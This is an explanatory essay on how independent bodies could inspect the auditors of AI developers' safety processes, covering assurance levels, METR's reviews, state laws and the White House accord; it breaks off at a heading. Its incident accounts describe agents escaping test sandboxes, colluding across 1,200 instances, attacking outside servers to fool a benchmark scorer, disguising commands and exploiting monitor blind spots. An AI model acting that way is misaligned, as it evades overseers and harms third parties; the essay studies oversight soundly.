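# How independent bodies can judge the auditors of AI developers' safety processes

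## What does it mean to audit an AI auditor?

In an AI safety audit, an outside organisation examines how an AI company manages the risks of its models. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test those models and write risk reports themselves. Outsiders cannot easily check the reports, because many of the details they would need are confidential and take an expert to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent auditors with deep access to non-public information verify the companies' claims and measure their practices against relevant standards.

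This leaves a further problem, since a reader who could not check the company cannot check the auditor either. The usual answer in other industries is a third party. The developer is the AI company, the auditor is the outside organisation that examines it and reports a conclusion, and the overseer is an independent body that judges the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues describe the overseer's job as "auditing the auditors", and their model for it is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The overseer does not audit the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that it should carry out no evaluations at all, because doing so would give it a conflict of interest. ("Independent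 verification organisation" is the term in several US laws and bills for a private body, licensed or designated by a government, that assesses AI systems or developers.)

The auditor examines the developer's safety process, which is everything the developer does to manage risk, such as risk assessment, model testing, monitoring, security, release decisions and incident response. For example, AI developers let AI agents write and run code inside the company, and an agent sometimes works around a restriction to finish its task. To monitor for this, a developer can have a second AI model read the record of each session and flag suspicious ones for staff. OpenAI runs a system of this kind. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because of deliberate tests by OpenAI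 staff, and no real session reached the highest level.

Those figures count only what the monitor caught. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported separately, but this is a fairly weak test, since employees report only what they happen to notice. The software is also just one part of the process. People decide which agents the monitor covers, what counts as severe, who reads the alerts and what happens afterwards. OpenAI later paused internal deployment of a new model after incidents that included the model learning the blind spots of an approval system. It then rebuilt its safeguards, which had checked whether each single action was allowed, to follow whole sequences of actions.

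### Testing a model, auditing a developer, inspecting an audit

In this example, someone testing the model gives the agent tasks with an incentive to break a rule and records how often it does so. The result describes one version of one model in one set-up.

Auditing the process means finding out whether the monitoring works as the developer claims. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their developers, spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking to find weaknesses) part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. An overseer inspecting such an audit would examine the auditor's work rather than test the monitor itself. Its staff would ask which part of the system the auditor attacked, who chose that part, what kinds of attack the auditor tried, and whether three weeks of testing could support the written conclusion.

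Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why people who treat an accurate model test as an audit of the developer, a common mistake, can reach false conclusions about the company. A developer runs many systems at once, and an internal research tool may have wider permissions than the product that outsiders tested. Somebody may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. The public service may also be well defended while the model weights (the files that make up the trained model) are not, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards.

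*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the developer applies it are enough to contain the risk. A developer could comply by reading every alert within the time it promised, but still fail an adequacy review because its monitor never covered the agents with the widest access. An overseer has to know which question the auditor set out to answer before judging how well the auditor answered it.

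### Four things an overseer can judge

An auditor's independence depends on its ties to the developer, including fees, shareholdings and hopes of future work. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which banks paid to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Brundage and colleagues add that a fee that does not depend on the result is insufficient protection, because an auditor may still expect to lose future contracts or access after an unfavourable finding. Shared backgrounds can also weaken independence, though less directly. Many evaluators come from the same professional and social circles as the developers' staff and think about AI risk in similar ways, which a register of shareholdings would not show.

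Staff competence is specific to the kind of work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an overseer approve auditors only for defined categories, so that a body qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to assess cyberattack capabilities. Auditing a safety process also takes skills that a good model tester may lack, such as interviewing staff and working out from decision records how a release came about.

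Auditing an auditor also means checking whether its method is valid. Kalkar and colleagues stress that applying a method properly does not establish that the method can support the intended claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) provides an example. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to take harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Part of its evidence came from honeypots, which are staged situations where a model has a chance to misbehave and no obvious reason to think that anyone is watching. METR expected that models can recognise these situations as artificial. If they can, good behaviour in a honeypot is poor evidence about behaviour elsewhere, however skilfully the honeypot was built. Anthropic used the method here, but an auditor who relied on honeypots would have the same problem.

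Finally, a reviewer can judge how the auditor performed in a particular audit, given the access and time it had. A firm with expert staff, a well-tested method and no ties to the developer can still take the developer's word on something it could have checked. Time pressure makes that more likely, and Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded very short turnaround times from evaluators. Conversely, an auditor paid directly by the developer may do meticulous work.

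Independence, competence, method validity and performance differ a good deal in how hard they are to judge. An overseer can assess independence and competence once for a whole firm, before it has audited anyone, mostly from documents about its ownership, contracts and qualifications. Judging whether a method is valid takes research. Judging performance requires examining the record of an actual audit, and only performance bears directly on whether a given published conclusion deserves belief. The public would therefore learn very little about how well licensed auditors do their work from a scheme that checked only independence and competence.

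### What an audit can claim

Whether an auditor performed well depends on what it claimed to have shown. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for such claims, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL), which ties the strength of a conclusion to how much access and time the auditor had and what it still had to assume.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
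| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; test access to one system, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
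| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously; full access to all models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that assume active deception; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, such as hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; tampered hardware |

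In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, and thought the two upper levels were not yet feasible. They counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement to several million dollars a year at the highest level. The scale is a proposal, and they describe its definitions as preliminary sketches.

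The scale is useful to an overseer because it sets what the evidence has to support. An auditor who tests a system from outside for three weeks and reports finding no sign that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks may have done an excellent AAL-1 audit. It would be a bad audit if the auditor concluded from the same evidence that the developer's defences against misuse are sound. A low level therefore does not count against the auditor. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value, and anyone relying on the result can see this from the level.

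### Why results alone do not reveal quality

The share of audits an auditor gets right can be a poor measure of its ability to detect failures. Suppose that in 10 of 100 audits, the developer has a serious failure in its safety process. An auditor who passes every developer without reading any documents is right 90 times. An auditor who catches 8 of the 10 failures and raises 5 false alarms among the 90 sound developers is right 93 times (8 + 85), which is only three percentage points better.

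With 8 false alarms instead of 5, the two auditors tie at 90, and with 9 the diligent one falls behind. It also falls behind when failures are rarer. If only 2 developers in 100 had a serious failure, the auditor who passes everyone would be right 98 times, and the diligent one, at its original rates of detection and false alarm, about 94 times. There are only a handful of leading developers, so an auditor may need years to complete 100 audits. Over ten audits that include one developer with a serious failure, the expected scores are 9 for the auditor who passes everyone and 9.3 for the diligent one.

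All of this assumes that somebody eventually learns the right answer. Most missed failures probably never come to light, although nobody can reliably count them. A flaw in a safety process causes visible harm only after some further event. If a monitor has a blind spot, for example, an agent has to act inside it, and then the monitor that should have recorded the act misses it. Thefts can also go undetected. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two leading developers that have lost AI research secrets to thieves, and they think many more cases remain unknown. Developers also change their systems so often that an audit conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks, which makes it hard to trace a later accident back to something the auditor overlooked.

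An auditor's final report may also leave out problems the auditor caught, because auditors usually work with the developer and let it fix them before anything is published. A skilled auditor's report may therefore look as clean as a lazy one's.

The public evidence is therefore likely to make the less diligent auditor look better. If, for illustration, one missed failure in ten becomes known, the auditor who passed everyone has one known error from its ten missed failures. The diligent auditor missed two failures, and probably neither is known, but it also wrongly failed five developers, each of which has good reason to complain publicly.

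### A deficient audit and an unsafe developer

An overseer that cannot rely on outcomes has to check whether the auditor's evidence supports its conclusion. Financial oversight already works this way. In the PCAOB's *Staff Update and Preview of 2022 Inspection Observations* (2023), the most serious kind of deficiency is that the accounting firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to support its opinion when it issued its report. The PCAOB says that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially wrong, except in cases where it found the opinion itself to be incorrect.

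In practice, an audit can be deficient even when the accounts it approved are correct. The Center for Audit Quality's *Understanding the PCAOB's Latest Inspection Results* reports that 0.8% of inspections for 2009–2021 led a company to restate its accounts. The Center, an audit-industry body, offers the figure as reassurance, but it is only partly reassuring. The percentage is of all inspections, including those that found nothing wrong with the audit, so the rate among deficient audits must be higher. A restatement also requires someone to establish that the accounts were wrong, and an inspector who finds that evidence is missing still doesn't know what it would have shown.

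An overseer can ask whether the evidence an auditor had at the time justified what the auditor wrote. METR (2026) applied a similar test to an AI developer. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR based its agreement on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

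METR's sabotage review, from March, separately rates how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence, how strong the reasoning was, and whether METR agrees. On the main claim of Anthropic's report, METR found the presentation sufficient and the reasoning to have significant issues, but agreed with the claim.

Applying this standard to the 100 audits gives a very different ranking. The auditor who passed everyone was right 90 times, but all 100 of its audits were deficient because it had no evidence for any of its conclusions. The standard also protects careful auditors. If an auditor does everything an AAL-2 audit requires and is still deceived by a sophisticated fraud, its conclusion is false, but its audit may not be deficient.

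### Evidence that belongs to someone else

An auditor's work is hard to check because the evidence comes from the developer, and most people are not allowed to see it. For the sabotage review, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and a version of its report with five passages that the public version omits. It also answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed METR's findings. METR first recorded a significant issue with the information about whether Anthropic's training rewards a model for seeking power, but lowered this to a minor issue after Anthropic privately supplied further results from a scan of its training environments. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had given those a basic check by hand. Readers of the published review learn that METR changed its rating and roughly why, but they cannot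 examine the material that led to the change.

METR says that the redacted passages did not greatly influence its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Both statements may well be correct, but an overseer could confirm them only by reading what the companies held back. Without that access, an overseer would have to take METR's word, as the public does.

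Even an overseer that read everything the auditor had would see only a selection of the evidence, often one that the developer made. If a developer never mentioned a group of agents that run outside its monitoring, the auditor's evidence could fully support its conclusion and the conclusion would still be wrong. Brundage and colleagues regard proof of completeness as very hard to obtain, because a small omission can have large consequences. So an overseer also has to ask why the auditor believed it had seen enough, and most of the records needed to answer that question also belong to the developer.

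## Who checks AI safety auditors today?

As of December 2026, no independent body routinely inspects finished audits of the leading AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues write that the institutions that could do so, such as accreditation hubs and adjudication bodies, are still at an early stage, and that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. US states, the European Union and the White House have produced rules or agreements that mention outside auditors. Most of these deal with who may audit and how often a developer needs an audit, and few cover the auditor's actual work.

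### The audits so far

There is not yet much auditing work to inspect. The audits that come closest to examining a safety process are embedded assessments, in which a developer gives outsiders employee-like access to its staff, documents and internal systems, usually at its own offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, count METR's red-teaming of part of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026 as the first. They treat it as a pilot, with very few people, little time and a narrow range of internal activity. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the part it tested, but the exercise is weak evidence either way about the rest of the monitoring.

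METR's next engagement of this kind followed an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when the agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way.

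The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover and requested one of the questions, which was whether the benchmark's design had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the break-in went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. This audit of the incident is therefore not evidence that OpenAI responded well.

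The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because their early drafts had gaps in the data. In the first two periods on site, they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' sessions, which came from a search for signs of intrusion. In the third, they received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not those agents had attacked anything. Wijk and colleagues say the report was significantly expanded and revised because of the return visits. If the work had ended after two days, an outsider could not easily have seen how much the selection of transcripts had shaped it.

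The report gives two figures for how complete the evidence was, and one is much better supported than the other. To check whether the transcripts covered the message board, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A random sample of 100 supports "over 95%" with 95% confidence only if the investigators failed to trace at most one message. An inspector could check that count from the audit file without speaking to OpenAI.

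The other figure is OpenAI's estimate that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication in the software repository, where the agents used several channels. The investigators found this consistent with what they had seen but did not look into it carefully. Wijk and colleagues disclose this difference in how they checked the two figures. An overseer would want to catch an auditor who wrote only "95%" in both places, because readers could not tell which figure the auditor had tested and which came from the developer.

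The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained commands that an agent had disguised as other commands. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

Many transripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents wrote well over 1,000 pages, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues say they had no robust protection against deliberate deception by the analysis agents. They noticed no lies, but are not confident that they would have. To judge this part of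 the audit, an overseer would need to understand how such agents fail, and to see what instructions they received and how much of their output a person checked.

METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues give for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. The credits could be used only to analyse OpenAI's own data, so they gave the investigators little incentive to favour OpenAI. But the depth of the investigation depended on how much free use OpenAI would provide and how fast it let the investigators use the model. OpenAI raised the speed limits at their request. The investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack at all, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

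That same summer, METR and Redwood each had one researcher test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The tests ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October.

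OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the assessment. A reader in late October could therefore learn that the monitoring had been flawed in July, but the only evidence that it had improved was OpenAI's own statement.

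METR has done a large share of the published work. It lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, as well as pre-release tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models. An auditor that returns to the same developer learns where to look, but it may also stop questioning things a newcomer would find odd. Any weakness in METR's methods could also affect much of the public record. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned, as AFP reported, that a handful of entities should not control the oversight.

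Concentration also means that one small organisation holds confidential material from competing companies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for access to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes that the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident. This is METR's own assessment, and a developer deciding how much to show an auditor would presumably prefer an independent one.

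Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to become continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They discuss seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, contractual terms, disclosure, and escalation of serious findings. None covers who would check the evaluator's work.

### Disputes about independence

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced a commercial auditor: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developer intends) and test their safeguards. These tasks mostly test models, but Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged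 that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture will do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic will appoint other evaluators.

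Accenture already had other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, with Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Such ties are relevant to an open letter published on the same day as the September announcement, in which more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP reports three minimum conditions from the letter: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and its pay should not depend on what it finds.

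Anthropic does not own Accenture, and nothing in the announcement ties payment to findings. The condition on other business is harder for Accenture to meet. Its defenders could say that Accenture is very large and earns only a small part of its income from Anthropic, so a lot depends on what "significant" means and who decides. The amount Accenture is investing also gives it a reason to care about future contracts across the industry, and Brundage and colleagues' worry about lost contracts applies even when a fee is fixed in advance. None of this shows that Faculty will do bad work, and in December 2026 the arrangement was too new for anyone to judge.

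AFP reports that some critics doubt METR is independent, since it has connections to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. One of these critics is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Both claims can be true, because that restriction does not cover friendships, former jobs or money from investors.

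But a tie to Anthropic's investors does not establish that METR was lenient with Anthropic. In its published reviews, METR called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate and found gaps in the company's monitoring. This is some evidence against leniency, but it is limited because nobody knows what a more hostile auditor would have found with the same access. METR announced in August that it had raised funding commitments of around $71 million over six months. An overseer with the right to see who made those commitments, and what stakes they hold in AI companies, could largely resolve the dispute about ties by checking the criticism and the reply against the same records. The dispute is likely to recur, because METR was in talks in September to take part in embedded evaluation at Anthropic with its own funding.

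Researchers disagree about embedded assessment. Kalkar and colleagues think it could lead to industry capture, since the developer controls the terms, and that it encourages a narrow, developer-centred idea of what evaluation is for. Charnock and colleagues argue that some risks depend on live internal systems that outsiders can hardly assess from documents alone. Both points seem partly right. An auditor who stays outside keeps more distance from the developer but has to trust more of what it reports, which is probably a bigger problem when auditing a safety process than when testing a model. Charnock and colleagues propose agreeing terms for access rights and independence beforehand, but this helps only if someone notices when a developer breaks them.

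Outside testers can also cause accidents. Developers attributed some of the 2026 incidents to test environments misconfigured by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for them. Developers have an interest in blaming a contractor, but their explanation may still be correct. Checking it would require the developer's instructions, the configuration the contractor built, and the record of who approved it. An overseer that could examine only the auditor's written conclusions would see none of this evidence, and those conclusions can be accurate even when a badly isolated test lets an agent do damage elsewhere.

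### Licences in some states, audits in others

California and Illinois have each enacted half of a system. Under California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency designates organisations as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues report that organisations will need this designation by 2028 to act as IVOs, but that no developer has to hire one. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, both measures govern only entry to the market.

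Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Qualified professionals must do the audits, but Kalkar and colleagues' outline of the law mentions no agency that approves them. Charnock and colleagues quote the duty as an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which suggests a compliance review. The auditor may also have to judge whether the developer's safety framework is good enough, depending on how demanding the section's other requirements are. One of them is to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and a developer can meet a duty to describe its approach even if the approach is poor, as long as the description is accurate.

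An Illinois developer could hire an auditor with a California designation. The public would learn from the designation that the auditor had once persuaded a California agency of its expertise, but would learn nothing about the Illinois audit.

Connecticut's HB 5222, an omnibus law from May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. Connecticut chooses both the auditors and the standards, which gives it more control than California has, at least on paper. But the IVOs would assess AI systems, not the safety processes of the companies behind them. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

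Two federal proposals would license IVOs and require developers to undergo their assessments. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license most IVOs to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. Neither was law when Kalkar and colleagues wrote.

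If the FRONTIER AI Act applied to six developers, for illustration, its twice-yearly assessments would total 12 a year, few enough for an overseer to examine every one instead of sampling. But someone would have to have that job, and Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the bills acknowledge the lack of standards or authorities for assessing IVOs and rely on guidance from existing bodies to fill the gap.

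Under their definition, a designation and oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and checks that they continue to meet the requirements. If those requirements are expertise, independence and documented methods, the gap can easily persist, because the body can renew a designation every year by checking staff lists, contracts and manuals without ever opening an audit file.

### The White House accord

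The agreement that covers the most prominent developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes four layers of oversight: each company monitors its models through internal controls, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator independently checks the same thing, and an independent board committee oversees both sets of reports.

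The developer's board committee is the only body in the accord that looks at the external auditor's work. It is not an overseer in the sense used here, because its directors are responsible for the interests of the company under audit, which also pays the auditor. Directors who do not run the company may well be tougher on the company than its managers are, and they could ask an auditor awkward questions about what it left out. But the accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

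According to the National Law Review, the accord also sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no testing methods and no duty to publish results. It provides for no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise compliance. The public may end up relying on the companies' own statements about whether they passed.

Desai (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune. She argues that two developers could both honour the accord with assessments of vastly different rigour, and that an assessor could review safety controls it had helped to design. She therefore wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review of the assessors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Her description of the accord agrees with the National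 Law Review's, which is some reason to accept it, but her proposed remedy deserves more caution.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for the companies' commitments. According to Reuters, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

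An auditor hired on the last permitted day could thus start work a month before the standards for its audit are due. This may not matter if the first audit comes later, but it would if the companies presented the hiring itself as a sign that their controls were sound. The auditor's job has also changed somewhat. Under the accord, it assesses whether the company's controls operate as intended, while under the December statement it will "monitor model safety". An auditor could claim to do this by testing models without looking at how the company makes decisions.

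The White House's December statement, as Reuters reported it, named no auditor for any of the signatories. Anthropic had announced its arrangement with Accenture 11 days before the accord, and OpenAI's work with METR and Redwood came earlier still. Either company could present an existing arrangement as its audit under the accord, which sets no qualifications that would rule one out. But they may not do so, and the deadline for hiring an auditor had not yet passed when the White House made its statement.

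### Europe, and the standards bodies

The EU's AI Act has a system for overseeing auditors, but it covers different products. For some high-risk AI systems, a private "notified body" has to assess the system before it goes on sale. National authorities designate and monitor these bodies. A notified body must give the authority relevant documents on request, including the developer's, and the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

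General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude fall outside this arrangement. The Act's code of practice for them, which developers sign voluntarily, requires signatories whose models pose systemic risks to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. One exception is when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. This requirement covers only tests of models, so an evaluator could meet it without checking who reads the alerts from the developer's monitoring.

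Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, together with any available reports from external evaluators. The AI Office can read the evaluators' conclusions, demand documents from the developer, or evaluate the model itself. These powers help it judge the developer, but they would reveal a bad evaluation only indirectly, for instance if the AI Office's own tests gave a very different answer. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it cannot use that power to fine a careless evaluator.

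Accreditation provides the most developed checks on auditors outside government. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. The systems themselves must meet a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers matters such as a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI risk. National accreditation bodies decide whether a firm is competent to certify these systems. Under the general rules for accreditation, they can read the firm's past audit files, watch its staff at work, and suspend or withdraw its accreditation if it performs badly.

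At least one leading developer has gone through such an audit. Schellman, Desai's firm, certified Anthropic's AI management system in January 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. So a frontier developer can open some of its processes to an auditor whose own work is subject to outside review. But in a management-system audit, an auditor can establish that a company has a procedure for assessing risks, assigns people to it and keeps records, and still be unable to tell whether an agent could evade the monitor. METR's employee was trying to find that out in March, without oversight from an accreditation body.

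The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has also written its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for third-party assessments. It is probably most useful in negotiation, where an evaluator can cite it if a developer offers only two days and a hand-picked set of documents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Forum has since endorsed embedded assessments and outlined conditions for their credibility. Adopting AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator that ignored it would risk little beyond damage to its reputation.

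### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules on the points that matter for judging an auditor. For the US laws and bills, "none reported" means Kalkar and colleagues mention no such provision in their outline. The full legal text may contain one, and agencies may add one when they write detailed rules.

| Rule | Who may audit | Does anyone review finished audits? | May an overseer see the audit file? | Sanctions on the auditor |
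|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | IVOs that the Government Operations Agency designates | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Auditors on the state register, by 2029 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Independent, qualified professionals | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted pilot) | Up to five IVOs that the state selects | None reported | None reported | None reported |
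| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | IVOs with a licence through the Department of Commerce | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | IVOs with a licence, mainly from CAISI | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Any external auditor the developer picks | Only the developer's own board committee | No provision | None |
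| EU code of practice, general-purpose models (voluntary) | Adequately qualified independent external evaluators | The AI Office receives available reports | No specific right to the evaluator's file | None; the Commission can fine developers under the Act |
| EU AI Act, some high-risk systems | Notified bodies | National authorities monitor the bodies | Yes, on request | Restriction, suspension or loss of designation |
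| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification firms | Accreditation bodies, by sampling | Yes | Suspension or loss of accreditation |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Evaluators that accept its conditions | No | No | None |

The two rows that show a clear right to see the audit file cover high-risk products and management systems. For audits of a frontier developer's safety process, the rows with legal force come from the states, and the public information about them mainly covers who may do the audits or when a developer must commission one.

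Entry rules can still help. Designation can exclude a firm that the developer owns or one with no relevant staff, and a public register at least shows who is in the market. But two firms with the same Californian designation could do very different audits. One might spend three months inside a developer, attack its monitoring and trace a sample of alerts to the people who handled them. The other might read the developer's slides, interview two managers and issue a report with the same conclusion. The firms could have identical staff lists, manuals and fees, so checks at entry might not distinguish them.

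An agency with the power to revoke designations would not necessarily do better. It would need a reason to revoke one, and without access to finished audits it would have to wait for a complaint or a disaster. The developer is unlikely to complain about the second firm, which took up less staff time and found nothing embarrassing.

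## How can an audit be inspected without auditing the developer again?

An overseer can inspect a finished audit by reading the auditor's records and questioning the staff who did the work, without contacting the audited company. The PCAOB has inspected accounting firms this way for more than twenty years. Its procedure is the most complete model for an overseer of AI auditors, although parts would need to change.

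### One inspection, from selection to finding

The PCAOB inspects accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. It inspects a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 of these companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the inspectors choose which of the firm's audits to examine, partly at random and partly by risk, and the firm cannot limit or influence the choice. In the 2025 inspections, they examined 64 audits at each of the four largest firms, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

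The inspectors review only selected areas of an audit. They usually pick areas that are complex, where serious errors are more likely, or where auditors have often fallen short before. In the manufacturer's audit, they might pick the value of unsold stock. They read the audit firm's work papers on that area, which record what the firm tested and found, and interview the staff responsible.

Suppose the manufacturer's managers valued its inventory at $200 million and the audit firm accepted the figure. The inspectors look for evidence that the firm tested it, for example by counting a sample of the goods and comparing the managers' prices with recent sales. If the work papers contain only the managers' own spreadsheet and a note that the figure looked reasonable, the inspectors discuss the gap with the firm and may read further documents. If they still see a problem, they describe it on a PCAOB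 comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether the problem belongs in its report.

The inspectors do not value the stock themselves. They see only what the auditor kept and what the company has published, and they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. The PCAOB gives this as a reason why it often cannot say whether a deficient audit approved false accounts. The inspectors find that when the firm signed its opinion, it did not have enough evidence that the stock was worth $200 million, though that value may well be correct.

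The PCAOB can still report the deficiency even if the firm does the missing work after the inspection and finds that the figure was right. This seems fair, since investors had relied on the opinion before anyone did that work.

### What the public learns, and when

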